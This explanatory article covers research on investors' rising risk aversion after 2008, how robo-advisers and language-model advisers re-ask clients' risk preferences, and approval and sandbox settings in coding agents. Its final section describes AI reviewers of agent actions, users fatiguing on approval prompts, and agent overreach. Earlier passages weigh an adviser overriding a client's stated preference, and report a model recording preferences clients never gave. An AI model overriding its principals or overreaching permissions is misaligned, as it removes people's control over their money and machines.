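The simplest explanation, that clients had become poorer, seems to account for only a small part of the increase in their risk aversion. A person with a fixed utility function can become more cautious after a loss, as in the example of the gamble with €1,000 in hand. But clients' total wealth fell by only about 6% on average. Under constant relative risk aversion, this would raise their aversion to a gamble of fixed size by about 6%, while Guiso and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled.

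Prospect theory could produce a larger effect, but it would still predict little change among people who lost nothing. But the 295 clients without financial losses became as cautious as the rest, and their mean premium rose from €649 to €2,260. The result was similar for 184 clients who kept all their financial wealth at this bank, so hidden losses elsewhere are unlikely to explain it.

Clients may instead have worried about their future income. To test this, the researchers looked at people with secure incomes, again leaving out anyone with losses. Public employees faced little risk of dismissal at the time, yet their average premium rose by about €1,580, almost exactly as much as other people's. Retired clients, who had state-backed pensions, saw their premium rise by about €2,100, compared with €1,400 for those not yet retired. That difference was not statistically significant, but it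 is the opposite of what we would expect if worry about income had caused the rise. These groups had only about 95 people each, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate effect of insecure income.

The evidence counts against a third explanation, that clients became more cautious because they expected worse returns. Among those who gave usable estimates, the average expected return on a stock fund over the next year did fall, from 7.3% to 4.5%, but the clients whose expectations fell most were not the ones who became most cautious. Beliefs about the stock market also cannot explain the answers about the doors, where everyone knew the odds.

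Uncertainty about the odds may explain part of the change in answers to the four-level question. Of the clients who had estimated future returns in 2007, 27% declined to give an estimate in 2009. These clients became considerably more cautious than others on the four-level question, but not about the doors. That fits ambiguity aversion, since only the doors had known odds.

### Fear and the horror film

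In the abstract of their published 2018 article, Guiso and colleagues reject lost wealth and lower expected income as explanations and call fear a potential mechanism. They did not measure the clients' fear, so the case for it rests partly on ruling out alternatives. They did not rule out the change in interview method, which, like fear, would affect clients both with and without losses.

They therefore tested whether fear could have such an effect. In 2011, 249 students at Northwestern University answered the same two questions, with dollars in place of euros. About half first watched five minutes of the horror film *Hostel*, in which a young man is tortured in a basement. The film cost them nothing and contained no information about the economy, so changes in wealth, income or beliefs about the market could not explain any effect on their answers.

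The students who had watched it had an average risk premium of $3,198, which was $672 more than the $2,526 average for the others. Guiso and colleagues report this difference as a 27% lower certainty equivalent in a 2013 abstract of the paper and as a 27% higher risk premium in the 2017 text. The gamble is worth $5,000 on average, so the comparison group's certainty equivalent was $2,474, almost the same as its premium. Both descriptions are correct because $672 is about 27% of either amount.

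The researchers asked the later participants how much they liked horror films. Among those who disliked them, the premium was $2,124 without the film and $3,256 with it. Among the rest it was about $2,436 either way. This makes fear a more convincing explanation than, say, tiredness from watching a video.

The paper describes the film's effect as very similar to the change among the bank's clients, but $672 is less than half of the clients' average rise of €1,423. The students also answered minutes after the film, while the clients answered nine months after the collapse, when share prices had been recovering since March. The researchers excluded 27 students who stopped the film within the first minute. They argue that this hides part of the effect, since the most frightened students left, but it also means that the two groups were no longer fully random.

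*Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) tested professional traders with real money. At a financial trade fair, the researchers showed some traders an invented chart of a stock market boom and others a chart of a crash, and asked how they would invest in those conditions. Each trader then divided 200 Swiss francs between a safe account and a risky asset with known odds. Those who had seen the boom put 58% into the risky asset, while those who had seen the crash put in 45% and reported more fear. In a separate experiment, people took less risk when expecting painful electric shocks than when expecting mild ones.

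Later attempts to repeat the result with charts and similar prompts have failed. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann found in *Countercyclical risk aversion* that the boom and crash scenarios made no difference to students' investments. The scenarios did not reliably change the students' emotions either, which could explain the failure, but students who felt more fear did not invest less. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano found no systematic effect in *On the priming of risk preferences*, a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants from a broader population. Professionals may react more strongly than other people to a crash scenario, or the original result may have been a fluke. These failures do not refute the film and shock studies, which frightened people more directly, but each of those studies was a single experiment.

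### British investors during the same crisis

Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013), in *Who takes Risks When and Why*, reached a different conclusion about the same crisis. They surveyed customers of Barclays' online brokerage every three months, and 617 people took part at least once. Each time, customers divided an imaginary £100,000 between British shares and a safe investment paying 4%. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to make a high-risk investment, how risky the market seemed and how good they expected its returns to be.

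| Average answer | September 2008 | December 2008 | March 2009 | June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the £100,000 put into stocks | 56.0% | 52.8% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Willingness to make a high-risk investment | 3.34 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| How risky the market seemed | 4.76 | 5.17 | 5.15 | 4.52 |
| How good its returns would be | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 4.20 |

Customers took less risk and then more, while their self-rated willingness to take risks hardly changed. Weber and colleagues attribute the changes in risk-taking mainly to expectations. Customers put more into stocks when their ratings of future returns rose, and less when they came to see the market as riskier. This does not explain the largest fall in risk-taking, between December and March, when average ratings of risk and return barely changed.

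Customers also estimated the market's return and its likely range in percentages, but changes in these figures did not predict changes in how much risk people took. Changes in their ratings did, although the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.30) with the numerical estimates of risk. Someone who rates the market as "extremely risky" may therefore be expressing fear as much as a belief. If so, the two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the change in expectations described in one may be the fear described in the other.

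Guiso and colleagues suggest that the British study found stable attitudes because it began in September 2008, after the crisis had started. More than 90% of the first answers came in before Lehman collapsed, but the British market had already fallen by about 12% in three months. The choice of questions may matter more, because the British survey had no gamble with stated odds and so cannot show whether customers' aversion to known risks changed. Its participants were also mostly men who traded often, while the Italian sample came from a bank's ordinary savers.

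In June 2009, the British investors were again taking almost as much risk as before the collapse, while the Italian clients were still giving far more cautious answers than in 2007.

### Day-to-day change during the pandemic

If fear changes risk preferences, those preferences might also change with the daily news. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) surveyed Dutch adults aged 40 to 70 every day during two periods in 2020. They collected 2,020 sets of answers in March and another 246 in December from some of the same participants, but they did not follow the same people from day to day. Participants divided an imaginary €10,000 between earlier and later payments, some of which were uncertain, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each person's r.

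People who answered on days when hospital admissions for COVID-19 were growing faster were slightly more risk averse. When the daily growth rate was 73 percentage points higher, a very large difference, the median r was 1.77 instead of 1.69. For a small gamble, that would raise the risk premium by about 5%. An investment system could ignore a change of that size.

Even this small effect is uncertain. Everyone who answered on the same day faced the same hospital figures, so the study covers only 53 days of news, but its statistical tests treat each person as a separate observation. The people who answered on bad days may also have differed from those who answered on good ones. Among people who answered twice, the estimated effect was similar in size but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Two simpler measures, a choice among six gambles and a self-rating, showed no effect. Goossens and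 Knoef suggest that these measures are too coarse. They also propose that fear caused the effect, but they measured fear only once a year. The median r was the same in December as in March, so there is no sign that the pandemic had a lasting effect.

### What an AI system should do about each cause

A system that manages someone's savings sees the client's trades and requests, and several different causes can produce the same request. In the standard model that Guiso and colleagues use, the best share of wealth to hold in stocks is

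share in stocks = expected return above the safe rate / (r × variance of returns)

Suppose stocks are expected to return 4 percentage points more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). A client with r = 2 should hold 0.04 / (2 × 0.04) = 50% in stocks. If the client has €100,000 and stocks then fall by 40%, the €50,000 in stocks drops to €30,000 and the total to €80,000.

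| What else has changed | Best amount in stocks | Trade | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% of €80,000 = €40,000 | Buy €10,000 | Rebalance |
| The client has lost their job and must set aside €40,000 to live on | 50% of the other €40,000 = €20,000 | Sell €10,000 | Recompute |
| The client now expects stocks to return only 2 points more than the safe account | 25% of €80,000 = €20,000 | Sell €10,000 | Inform |
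| Fear has raised the client's r to 4 for now | 25% of €80,000 = €20,000 | Sell €10,000 | Wait and ask again |
| The client's r has risen to 4 for good | 25% of €80,000 = €20,000 | Sell €10,000 | Follow |

A system that inferred risk preferences from trades alone would record r = 4 in each of the last four cases. If the client then found a new job or saw better evidence about returns, the system would keep investing too cautiously.

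A change in wealth or income is the easiest cause to identify, because it leaves a record. The client's risk capacity has fallen, but their risk preference may be unchanged. The system can keep its estimate of r, recompute the portfolio, and reverse the portfolio change when the client's circumstances improve.

To find out whether beliefs are responsible, the system can ask what return the client expects and how far they think stocks might fall, and offer a gamble with stated odds. A client who is gloomy about stocks but as willing as before to take the gamble has probably changed their beliefs. The system should then show them the evidence and let them decide again. Nobody knows the true expected return, so a client who has considered the evidence and still expects less may be right. Weber and colleagues recommend asking investors about their expectations more often and giving them feedback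 on past ones. Their results suggest this may not always work, since a client may accept the figures and still feel that the market is too dangerous.

That feeling may be fear, which may pass. A client who sells after a crash because of a passing fear misses the recovery, which is a reason for an adviser to wait and ask again, and to resist the client's fear. But if the client's preference has really changed, waiting leaves them with a risk they have asked to avoid, and stocks may fall further. These studies do not show how long to wait, since the British investors recovered within three months of their low point while the Italian clients were still cautious nine months after the collapse.

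An AI system should defer to a lasting change in a client's willingness to take risks, even if fear started it. A client who had never lived through a crash may have misjudged in 2007 how they would feel in one, so their later answer may be better informed. Guiso and colleagues cite research by Malmendier and Nagel, who found that people who lived through the Great Depression reported less willingness to take financial risks decades later. But Cohn and colleagues note from the same research that people who have experienced low returns also expect lower returns, so even a change that lasts for decades may partly be a change in beliefs about returns.

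The questions that could separate these causes are weak evidence about any single client. About 55% of the Italian clients became more cautious about the two doors and 27% became less cautious. If nothing had changed between the surveys, errors would presumably have moved equal numbers each way, or about 41% each. A more cautious answer was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely after the crisis as it would have been without any general change. A system that began with even odds that a client's preference had shifted should raise its estimate to about 57% after such an answer. The same calculation gives 62% for the four-level question and, if the two questions' errors are independent, about 69% for both together.

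Asking a client again reduces the errors, but if the client is frightened, the fear will affect every answer given that day. The system can tell a passing fear from a lasting change only by comparing answers collected over months, and it has to choose a portfolio in the meantime.

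## A robo-adviser that asks its client again

An adviser has to ask the same client more than once to tell a passing fear from a lasting change in risk preference. Robo-advisers, automated services that choose and manage a client's investments, need a rule in their software for how often to ask. Those in the United States managed more than $600 billion by 2019, according to *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019), which presents a mathematical model of how often such a service should ask.

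### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Most robo-advisers follow the steps outlined in *Agentic AI* (2026). A new client fills in a questionnaire about their finances, goals, when they will need the money and how much risk they are willing to take. An algorithm assigns the client to a risk category, and each category has a model portfolio of low-cost funds. The software then invests new contributions and rebalances the portfolio by buying and selling funds to restore their planned proportions after prices move.

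Wealthfront, one of the first robo-advisers, asked clients how they would react to a large loss in a falling market, and whether they cared more about making gains or avoiding losses, or cared about both equally. According to *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), it combined the answers with facts such as years to retirement and the ratio of income to expenses to produce a score from 0.5 to 10. A different questionnaire might have given a different score. In an experiment the paper cites, six standard questionnaires gave the same investors only weakly correlated results.

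To build the portfolios, most robo-advisers use mean-variance analysis, which gives each possible portfolio a score:

score = expected return − (r / 2) × variance of returns

Here r is the client's risk aversion, which sets how heavily the score penalises variable returns. Suppose stocks return 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and a safe account pays no interest. For a client with r = 5, the scores are as follows.

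| Share in stocks | Expected return | Penalty for risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The rule that Guiso and colleagues used for the Italian bank clients gives the best share directly: 0.10 / (5 × 0.04) = 50%.

### The best interval between questions

In the model of Capponi and colleagues, a client's risk aversion rises with age, is higher in recessions, and changes with personal circumstances, such as income or a better understanding of finance. The adviser can track the client's age and the economy by itself, but it learns about personal changes only by asking. In their main example, the chance of a personal change is 5% each month, or about one change every 20 months. A typical change multiplies the client's risk aversion, r, by between 0.4 and 1.5.

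If clients always reported their risk aversion accurately, the adviser should ask every month. But the model assumes that recent returns distort the answers:

stated r = true r × e^(−β × average surprise)

A month's surprise is the market's return minus the expected return. The average covers the months since the adviser last asked, and β measures how strongly the client reacts. The client exaggerates their caution after bad months and understates it after good ones.

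Suppose a client's true r is 5, so the right share in stocks is 50%, and β is 4. Stocks then return 6 points less than expected in one month, which happens about one month in six. If the adviser asks at the end of that month, the client states an r of 6.4, and the adviser cuts the share to 39%. If the adviser asks only once a quarter and stocks return what was expected in the other two months, the average monthly surprise is −2 points. The client then states an r of 5.4, and the adviser cuts the share only to 46%.

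Asking less often can leave the client with the wrong share for longer after their risk preferences change. Suppose the client has a child and their true r rises to 8, for which the right share is 31%. An adviser that asks monthly will detect the change within weeks, while one that asks yearly may leave the client at 50% for most of a year.

Capponi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the adviser's average error as a percentage of the client's true risk tolerance (1/r). The right share in stocks is roughly proportional to that tolerance. With β = 4 and the market figures above, the formula gives these results.

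| Months between questions | Average distortion in each answer | Average chance of a personal change since the last answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 5% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 7.5% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| 12 | 5.3% | 27.5% | 18.0% |

The best interval is about four months, and asking once a year is about as inaccurate as asking every month. The distortion is inversely proportional to the square root of the interval, so going from one month to four halves it, but halving it again would mean waiting 16 months. Meanwhile, the chance that an answer is out of date rises steadily. Each extra month of waiting therefore reduces the total error until about the fourth month and increases it after that.

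The adviser should ask a client who reacts half as strongly to returns (β = 2) every two or three months. The same interval suits a client with β = 4 whose circumstances change twice as often. The best interval is longer in volatile markets, because they produce larger surprises. A client whose personal circumstances never affect their risk aversion needs to answer only once. A designer who cannot measure β exactly can still choose a good interval, because any interval from three to six months comes within a percentage point of the smallest error.

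Wealthfront had a rule with a similar aim. It let clients change their risk score at most once a month, and encouraged people who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another investment manager.

The case for waiting rests on the debatable assumption that clients respond to the *average* return since the adviser last asked. Someone who checks their balance every morning may react to last week's fall however long ago the adviser last asked, and then a longer interval would not make their answer any calmer. The distortion may also last longer than it does in the model. The Italian clients still gave far more cautious answers nine months after Lehman collapsed, and if fear was the reason, an adviser asking every four months would have recorded it at least twice.

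The adviser could also try to remove the distortion from the client's answers. It sees the same returns as the client, so if it knew β, it could correct each answer and ask every month. Capponi and colleagues describe how to estimate β from the trades that similar investors make after gains and losses, but the adviser in their model does not use β to correct answers. A correction based on other people would be imprecise for any one client, but it would only need to work better than waiting.

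The adviser, not the client, should choose when to ask the questions. Capponi and colleagues expect that clients left to choose the timing will tend to get in touch after extreme returns, when their answers are most distorted.

### Holding steady in a recession

When a client is likely to become more cautious after losses, a robo-adviser should allow for this from the start. Such a client will hold more stocks after good returns and fewer after bad ones, so early luck has a larger effect on their final wealth. Capponi and colleagues find that the best response is generally to hold fewer stocks now than the client's present risk aversion alone would suggest.

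They then ask what the adviser should do when a recession arrives and the client wants to sell. In their figures from American business cycles, stocks return 6.6 percentage points a year more than a safe account during growth, with a standard deviation of 15.5%. During recessions, measured from the peak of the cycle to the trough, stocks return 13.7 points more, with a standard deviation of 17.3%. Dividing the extra return by the standard deviation gives the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, which is 0.43 in growth and 0.79 in recession. Clients therefore want to sell when the return per unit of risk is higher.

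The table compares three strategies that all hold 60% in stocks during growth. The Sharpe ratios follow from those figures, with the economy in recession a third of the time. The other columns come from ten-year simulations by Capponi and colleagues.

| Share in stocks during recessions | Sharpe ratio | Average ten-year return | Standard deviation | Worst 5% of runs fell below | Worst 1% of runs fell below |
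|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.53 | 74% | 49% | +6.7% | −11.7% |
| 60% | 0.56 | 88% | 59% | +8.5% | −11.8% |
| 78% | 0.57 | 104% | 74% | +9.1% | −13.4% |

Cutting stocks in recessions lowers the Sharpe ratio by more than buying extra stocks raises it. Capponi and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise of keeping 60% in stocks throughout. The adviser then doesn't have to work out when a recession has begun, which is hard at the time, or persuade a frightened client to take more risk. It can show the client figures like these and encourage them to keep their allocation unchanged.

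The obvious objection to keeping the weights steady is that the client has asked for less risk. The mean-variance rule gives a rough idea of how far steady weights depart from what the client wants. Holding 60% in stocks during growth suits a client with a risk aversion, r, of about 4.6. With the same r in a recession, the client should hold only stocks, because they then offer much more return for their risk. Holding 60% in a recession suits an r of 7.6, and cutting to 42% suits an r of 10.9. Steady weights therefore already allow for a rise in risk aversion of about two-thirds. If the client's risk aversion doubled, roughly the increase that Guiso and colleagues estimated, the rule gives 50%.

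A client with an r of 10.9 would also be right to ignore the Sharpe ratio. It measures how much return a portfolio earns for its risk but not how much risk the client should take, and a very cautious client may reasonably give up some return for smaller swings in value.

The objection is stronger under the model's own definitions, which class a reaction to recent returns as a bias but a rise in risk aversion during a recession as part of the client's *true* risk aversion. By those definitions, an adviser that keeps this client at 60% overrides a true preference. In practice nobody can separate the bias from the true change, because recessions and bad returns tend to come together and both produce the same cautious answer. Whether an adviser may ever override a true preference for the client's own good is an ethical question and cannot be answered with a Sharpe ratio.

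The argument also assumes that stocks will again return more in recessions, as they have on average, and that the client can wait for the recovery. The model treats personal changes as unrelated to the economy, but people are most likely to lose their jobs in a recession. A client who has to sell at the bottom to pay the rent will not earn the average ten-year return, and their earlier wish to sell may have reflected a fall in risk capacity that the adviser missed.

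### Paying for each question

That model treats asking as free, but Alsabah and colleagues count the client's time as a cost. Every month, their robo-adviser either picks a portfolio itself or asks the client to pick one, which they assume takes an hour. At the median American household income, an hour was worth $29.51, and the average account at the robo-adviser Betterment held about $37,500. One question therefore costs about 0.08% of the client's savings, and asking every month would cost nearly 1% a year.

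The client also makes mistakes. Each choice reflects a risk aversion drawn at random from a range around the true one. In the simulation, a client who ought to hold 40% in stocks in a moderately volatile market may pick anything from about 25% to 92%. The adviser works out what level of risk aversion would explain each choice, averages the results, and starts choosing by itself after a fixed number of questions. Five questions cut the typical error in the estimate from about 1.8 to 0.8 on a scale that runs from 2.2 to 8.3.

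Risk aversion in this model also depends on the market, so the adviser learns it separately for calm, moderate and volatile conditions. Asking five questions in each condition cost the client about 1.2% of their savings in total. Within two years, the adviser did almost as well as one that had known the client's risk aversion from the start. It also did better than the client would have done alone, even when choosing was free, because it acted on the average of the client's choices, which avoided most of their mistakes. Asking fewer questions improved the early results, but the adviser never learned the preference well. Asking more had the opposite effect.

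These results depend on clients being right on average. If a client panics in every volatile market and sells most of their stocks, the adviser will average five panicked choices and record the result as what the client wants in volatile markets. Alsabah and colleagues note that the method extends easily to clients who are consistently too cautious or too bold. But the adviser would need to know the direction and size of the error, which it can't learn from the client's choices alone.

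Their adviser also stops asking once it has its answers, because their model assumes that the client's preference in each kind of market never changes. Capponi and colleagues assume that preferences do change, but that errors in the answers come only from recent returns. Real clients presumably have changing preferences and also make other kinds of errors. An adviser for them would keep asking every few months and average the recent answers, giving older ones less weight. Nobody has tested either model on real clients, so the figures of four months and five questions only illustrate the reasoning and are not recommended settings.

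Asking again would be more worthwhile if the question took the client less effort to answer. In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) propose that the adviser describe one investment at a time by its possible gains and losses and their chances. The client scores it and says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. If the client never made errors, one such response would identify their risk aversion exactly. For clients who do make errors, Wang and Wong prove that the chance of an acceptable recommendation approaches 100% as the client scores more investments. Between contacts, the adviser applies the learned preference to new market conditions without consulting the client. The proof assumes a particular form of utility function, and the method, like the other proposals, is vulnerable to client errors that all go in one direction.

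### What the rules require

Advice rules limit a robo-adviser's choice among these policies. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm must check that an investment is suitable before recommending it. PwC's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II* lists the conditions. The investment must meet the client's objectives, including how much risk they want. The client must be financially able to bear the risks and have the knowledge and experience to understand them.

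An investment has to meet all these conditions, so risk capacity limits how much risk the client can take. Suppose a client with €40,000 wants half of it in stocks but cannot afford to lose more than €4,000. If the adviser plans for a 40% fall in the market, it can put at most €10,000, or 25%, into stocks. If a rich client dislikes risk, their high capacity is no reason for the adviser to raise their share of stocks.

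The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, publishes guidelines on how firms should meet the law. The first version (ESMA, 2012) already had separate sections on the reliability of client information and on updating it. ESMA broadened the guidelines in 2018 to take account of robo-advice, according to its *Final Report* (2022). Finance Magnates' *ESMA Updates Portfolio Management and Robo-Advisor Guidelines* reports that firms should also explain to clients why their information must be accurate, complete and up to date. The 2017 regulation that fills in the details of MiFID II requires firms that offer periodic suitability assessments to carry them out at least once a year. Based on Capponi and colleagues' figures, asking only once a year would be too rare for a client whose circumstances change often.

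Keeping a portfolio's weights steady can also fail the EU test, because a portfolio with 60% in stocks does not meet the objectives of a client who now wants 42%, whatever its Sharpe ratio. The adviser could explain the case for staying invested and ask again, which is close to what Capponi and colleagues recommend. Keeping the client at 60% without their agreement would be much harder to defend.

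American robo-advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as Capponi and colleagues note, so they must act in the client's best interest. That duty doesn't settle what to do when a client is frightened, since a firm could argue that either selling or staying put is in the client's best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a separate best-interest standard for brokers in 2019.

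British rules come from the same EU law. The handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, includes a copy of ESMA's 2018 *Guidelines on suitability*, which cover periodic assessment and the client's ability to bear losses. ESMA revised the guidelines after the UK had left the EU, so the revision does not bind British firms.

Alsabah and colleagues cite a 2017 proposal by Singapore's financial regulator that robo-advisers should resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client.

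### Language models as advisers

Many people now skip the questionnaire. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of American and British adults said they had used AI tools for financial guidance. A language model can ask any question in any order, so the quality of its questions matters more than with a fixed form.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, a laboratory study, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could find out what an investor wanted. Sixty participants each read a short story about an invented investor and played that person in a conversation with the model. The researchers knew the investor's preferences, such as a liking for steady dividends, so they could count how many the model had identified. The table compares the model with a human expert given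 the same instructions.

| Invented investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, takes measured risks | 78% | 78% |
| Wants steady income, cautious | 89% | 82% |
| Wants undervalued companies, takes risks | 89% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. Some participants confused technical terms, such as growth stocks and value stocks. When their answers were unsure or contradictory, the model sometimes recorded preferences they had never expressed. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small even in 2025, and the expert spoke to only three participants per investor. A current model would probably invent fewer preferences, but clients would still misunderstand the terms.

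In the second half of the study, participants discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them as investments. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation was 0.11 when the adviser had no profile, 0.48 when its profile captured most of the investor's preferences, and −0.23 when the profile was worse. With the worse profile, then, participants tended to prefer the less suitable companies. They rated their trust in the advisers with and without a profile about equally. A client is therefore unlikely to notice that the adviser has misunderstood them, so the adviser has to check its own record, for example by reading it back to the client.

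In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients who varied independently in age, income, savings, time horizon and stated risk preference, and measured which facts best predicted the recommended portfolios. In most of the models, stated risk preference carried 57% to 88% of the weight, and income hardly counted. The largest model, GPT-5.4, weighted the facts more evenly. An adviser that follows the stated preference this closely can seem to respect the client but fail the second condition of the EU test, which concerns risk capacity, because it would recommend a risky portfolio to someone who wants risk but cannot afford losses.

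To study what happens when people go back for more advice, Choukhmane and colleagues collected prompts from about 1,000 American adults, gave them to GPT-5.2, and simulated people who followed the answers year after year. Each request was independent, so the model had no record of what the person had said before. It recommended more saving and fewer stocks when prompts mentioned economic uncertainty. The researchers consider this sensible, since worried people have reason to build a reserve. But a model without a record cannot distinguish a client who worries every year from one who started worrying after last month's crash.

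The simulated portfolios also drifted with the market, because the model's advice did not restore their earlier mix of assets. If stocks fall by 40% and other assets keep their value, a portfolio that was 60% stocks becomes about 47% stocks. A client who follows such advice has a smaller proportion of their money in stocks after a crash, much as if they had asked to sell, although neither the client nor the adviser chose this.

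If the adviser keeps a record of earlier answers, it can also ask when an answer changes, which is a better reason to ask than the date. In the clarifying-question test by Bakshi and colleagues, each model saw a client's previous answer beside a new one that differed by one level. The test compared the question with a warning that such answers are unreliable. The warning roughly halved the change in recommended stocks, whether the new answer was a mistake or deliberate. After the question, the models ignored nearly all the mistakes and followed the deliberate changes in full. Young clients would probably gain most from being asked. Between 2007 and 2009, 53% of those under 40 changed their answer, compared with 34% of those aged 60 and over. A one-level change also moved the advice further for the younger group, by about 32 percentage points compared with about 25.

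Asking only when an answer changes would take most clients very little time. However, the replies in the test were scripted and clear, and the mistakes were slips that the client recognised at once. A client frightened by a crash has not made a slip, and if asked whether they really want less risk, they will say yes and mean it. The adviser should therefore ask them the same question again a few months later.

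## Approval settings in AI agents that act on a computer

An AI agent working on someone's computer may need permission several times an hour, whereas a robo-adviser can wait months between questions. Coding agents edit files, run commands and install software, and similar agents operate web browsers. Their users can approve each action, approve some kinds of action in advance, or let the agent run without asking. This choice can reveal a user's risk preference, since letting the agent run means accepting some chance of damage in return for less work, but people also change these settings for reasons that have little to do with risk.

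### What current products offer

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The main ones differ in what the agent does without asking.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in the project folder and runs commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes most files in the project folder |
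| Auto | Carries out most actions, after a second AI model has checked the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Carries out nearly everything, with no check |

Users can also add rules that allow a particular action, block it, or require the agent to ask first. An advance approval can be broader than the user wants. In "accept edits" mode, for example, someone who only wants to stop confirming edits is also no longer asked to confirm most deletions in that folder.

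OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate settings that affect risk. One controls the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can reach and ranges from read-only to full access. The other controls whether the agent asks for approval before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. A user who chooses "never" with a tight sandbox can lose little, while one who chooses it with full access could lose everything on the machine. A system that used only the approval setting would infer the same risk preference for both users.

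Both companies also let an AI model answer approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August and has since extended this to other plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A new user's session in auto mode is therefore almost no evidence of that user's risk preferences, but a deliberate switch back to manual approval is stronger evidence.

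### How the choice changes with experience

Before that change, Claude Code asked about each action unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, under this default, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

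The figures do not show that the same people doubled their use of automatic approval. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise may come from people discovering the setting and choosing what suited them.

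### Whether the type of action matters

If approval settings expressed a risk preference, people should delegate fewer dangerous actions than harmless ones. People say they do this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners and found that 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23% said they would never allow deletion.

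Experiments have found less caution. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave students 16 tasks in a web application, such as finding a user's record and deleting it. Fifty of the 73 students had an AI assistant and could also do the tasks by hand. These students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per updating task, and differences between the four types of task were not statistically significant. About half the variation in use of the assistant was between students. However, the researchers had told the students to make the deletions, and the records were not the students' own. Message counts also don't show whether students worded the dangerous requests more carefully.

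Salerno and colleagues describe another experiment, by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than the other two methods, partly because people set most of them to "ask" and then approved the action when prompted. Someone may therefore state a cautious preference in advance but not follow it when asked to approve an action.

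*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2%. The remaining 70% includes noise as well as differences in how each developer's preferences vary by activity, so a developer's usual setting is a poor guide to what they want for a particular job.

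People can differ consistently in their approval settings for reasons other than risk preference. The most direct evidence of a link between the two comes from a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite. Developers who were more willing to take risks would accept more autonomy, but so would those with more experience of AI.

### Four reasons to stop approving each action

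At least four explanations fit a switch to automatic approval, and each predicts something different about what the user will do next.

| Reason for the switch | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the risk | They know the agent's error rate and what an error could cost, and still let it run |
| The user believes the agent is reliable | They return to manual approval on learning that it makes more errors than they thought |
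| The user is tired of prompts | They miss more dangerous requests as prompts pile up, and notice them again when prompts are rare |
| The user supervises in another way | They watch and interrupt more, check changes afterwards or keep backups |

There is strong evidence that users tire of reviewing permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone could reflect careful reading. So the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The model behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

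Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so people at work may do better than 13.6%. The low stakes are less likely to explain the fall during a session, because they were the same throughout. The fall also matches a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about requests over time. An agent that treated repeated approvals as a stable preference would learn the most permissive settings from its most exhausted users, and Salerno and colleagues conclude that systems should not do this.

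The rise in interruptions suggests that some users move from approving each action to watching for problems. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support for a change in supervision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. People who can give precise instructions may need to approve fewer steps.

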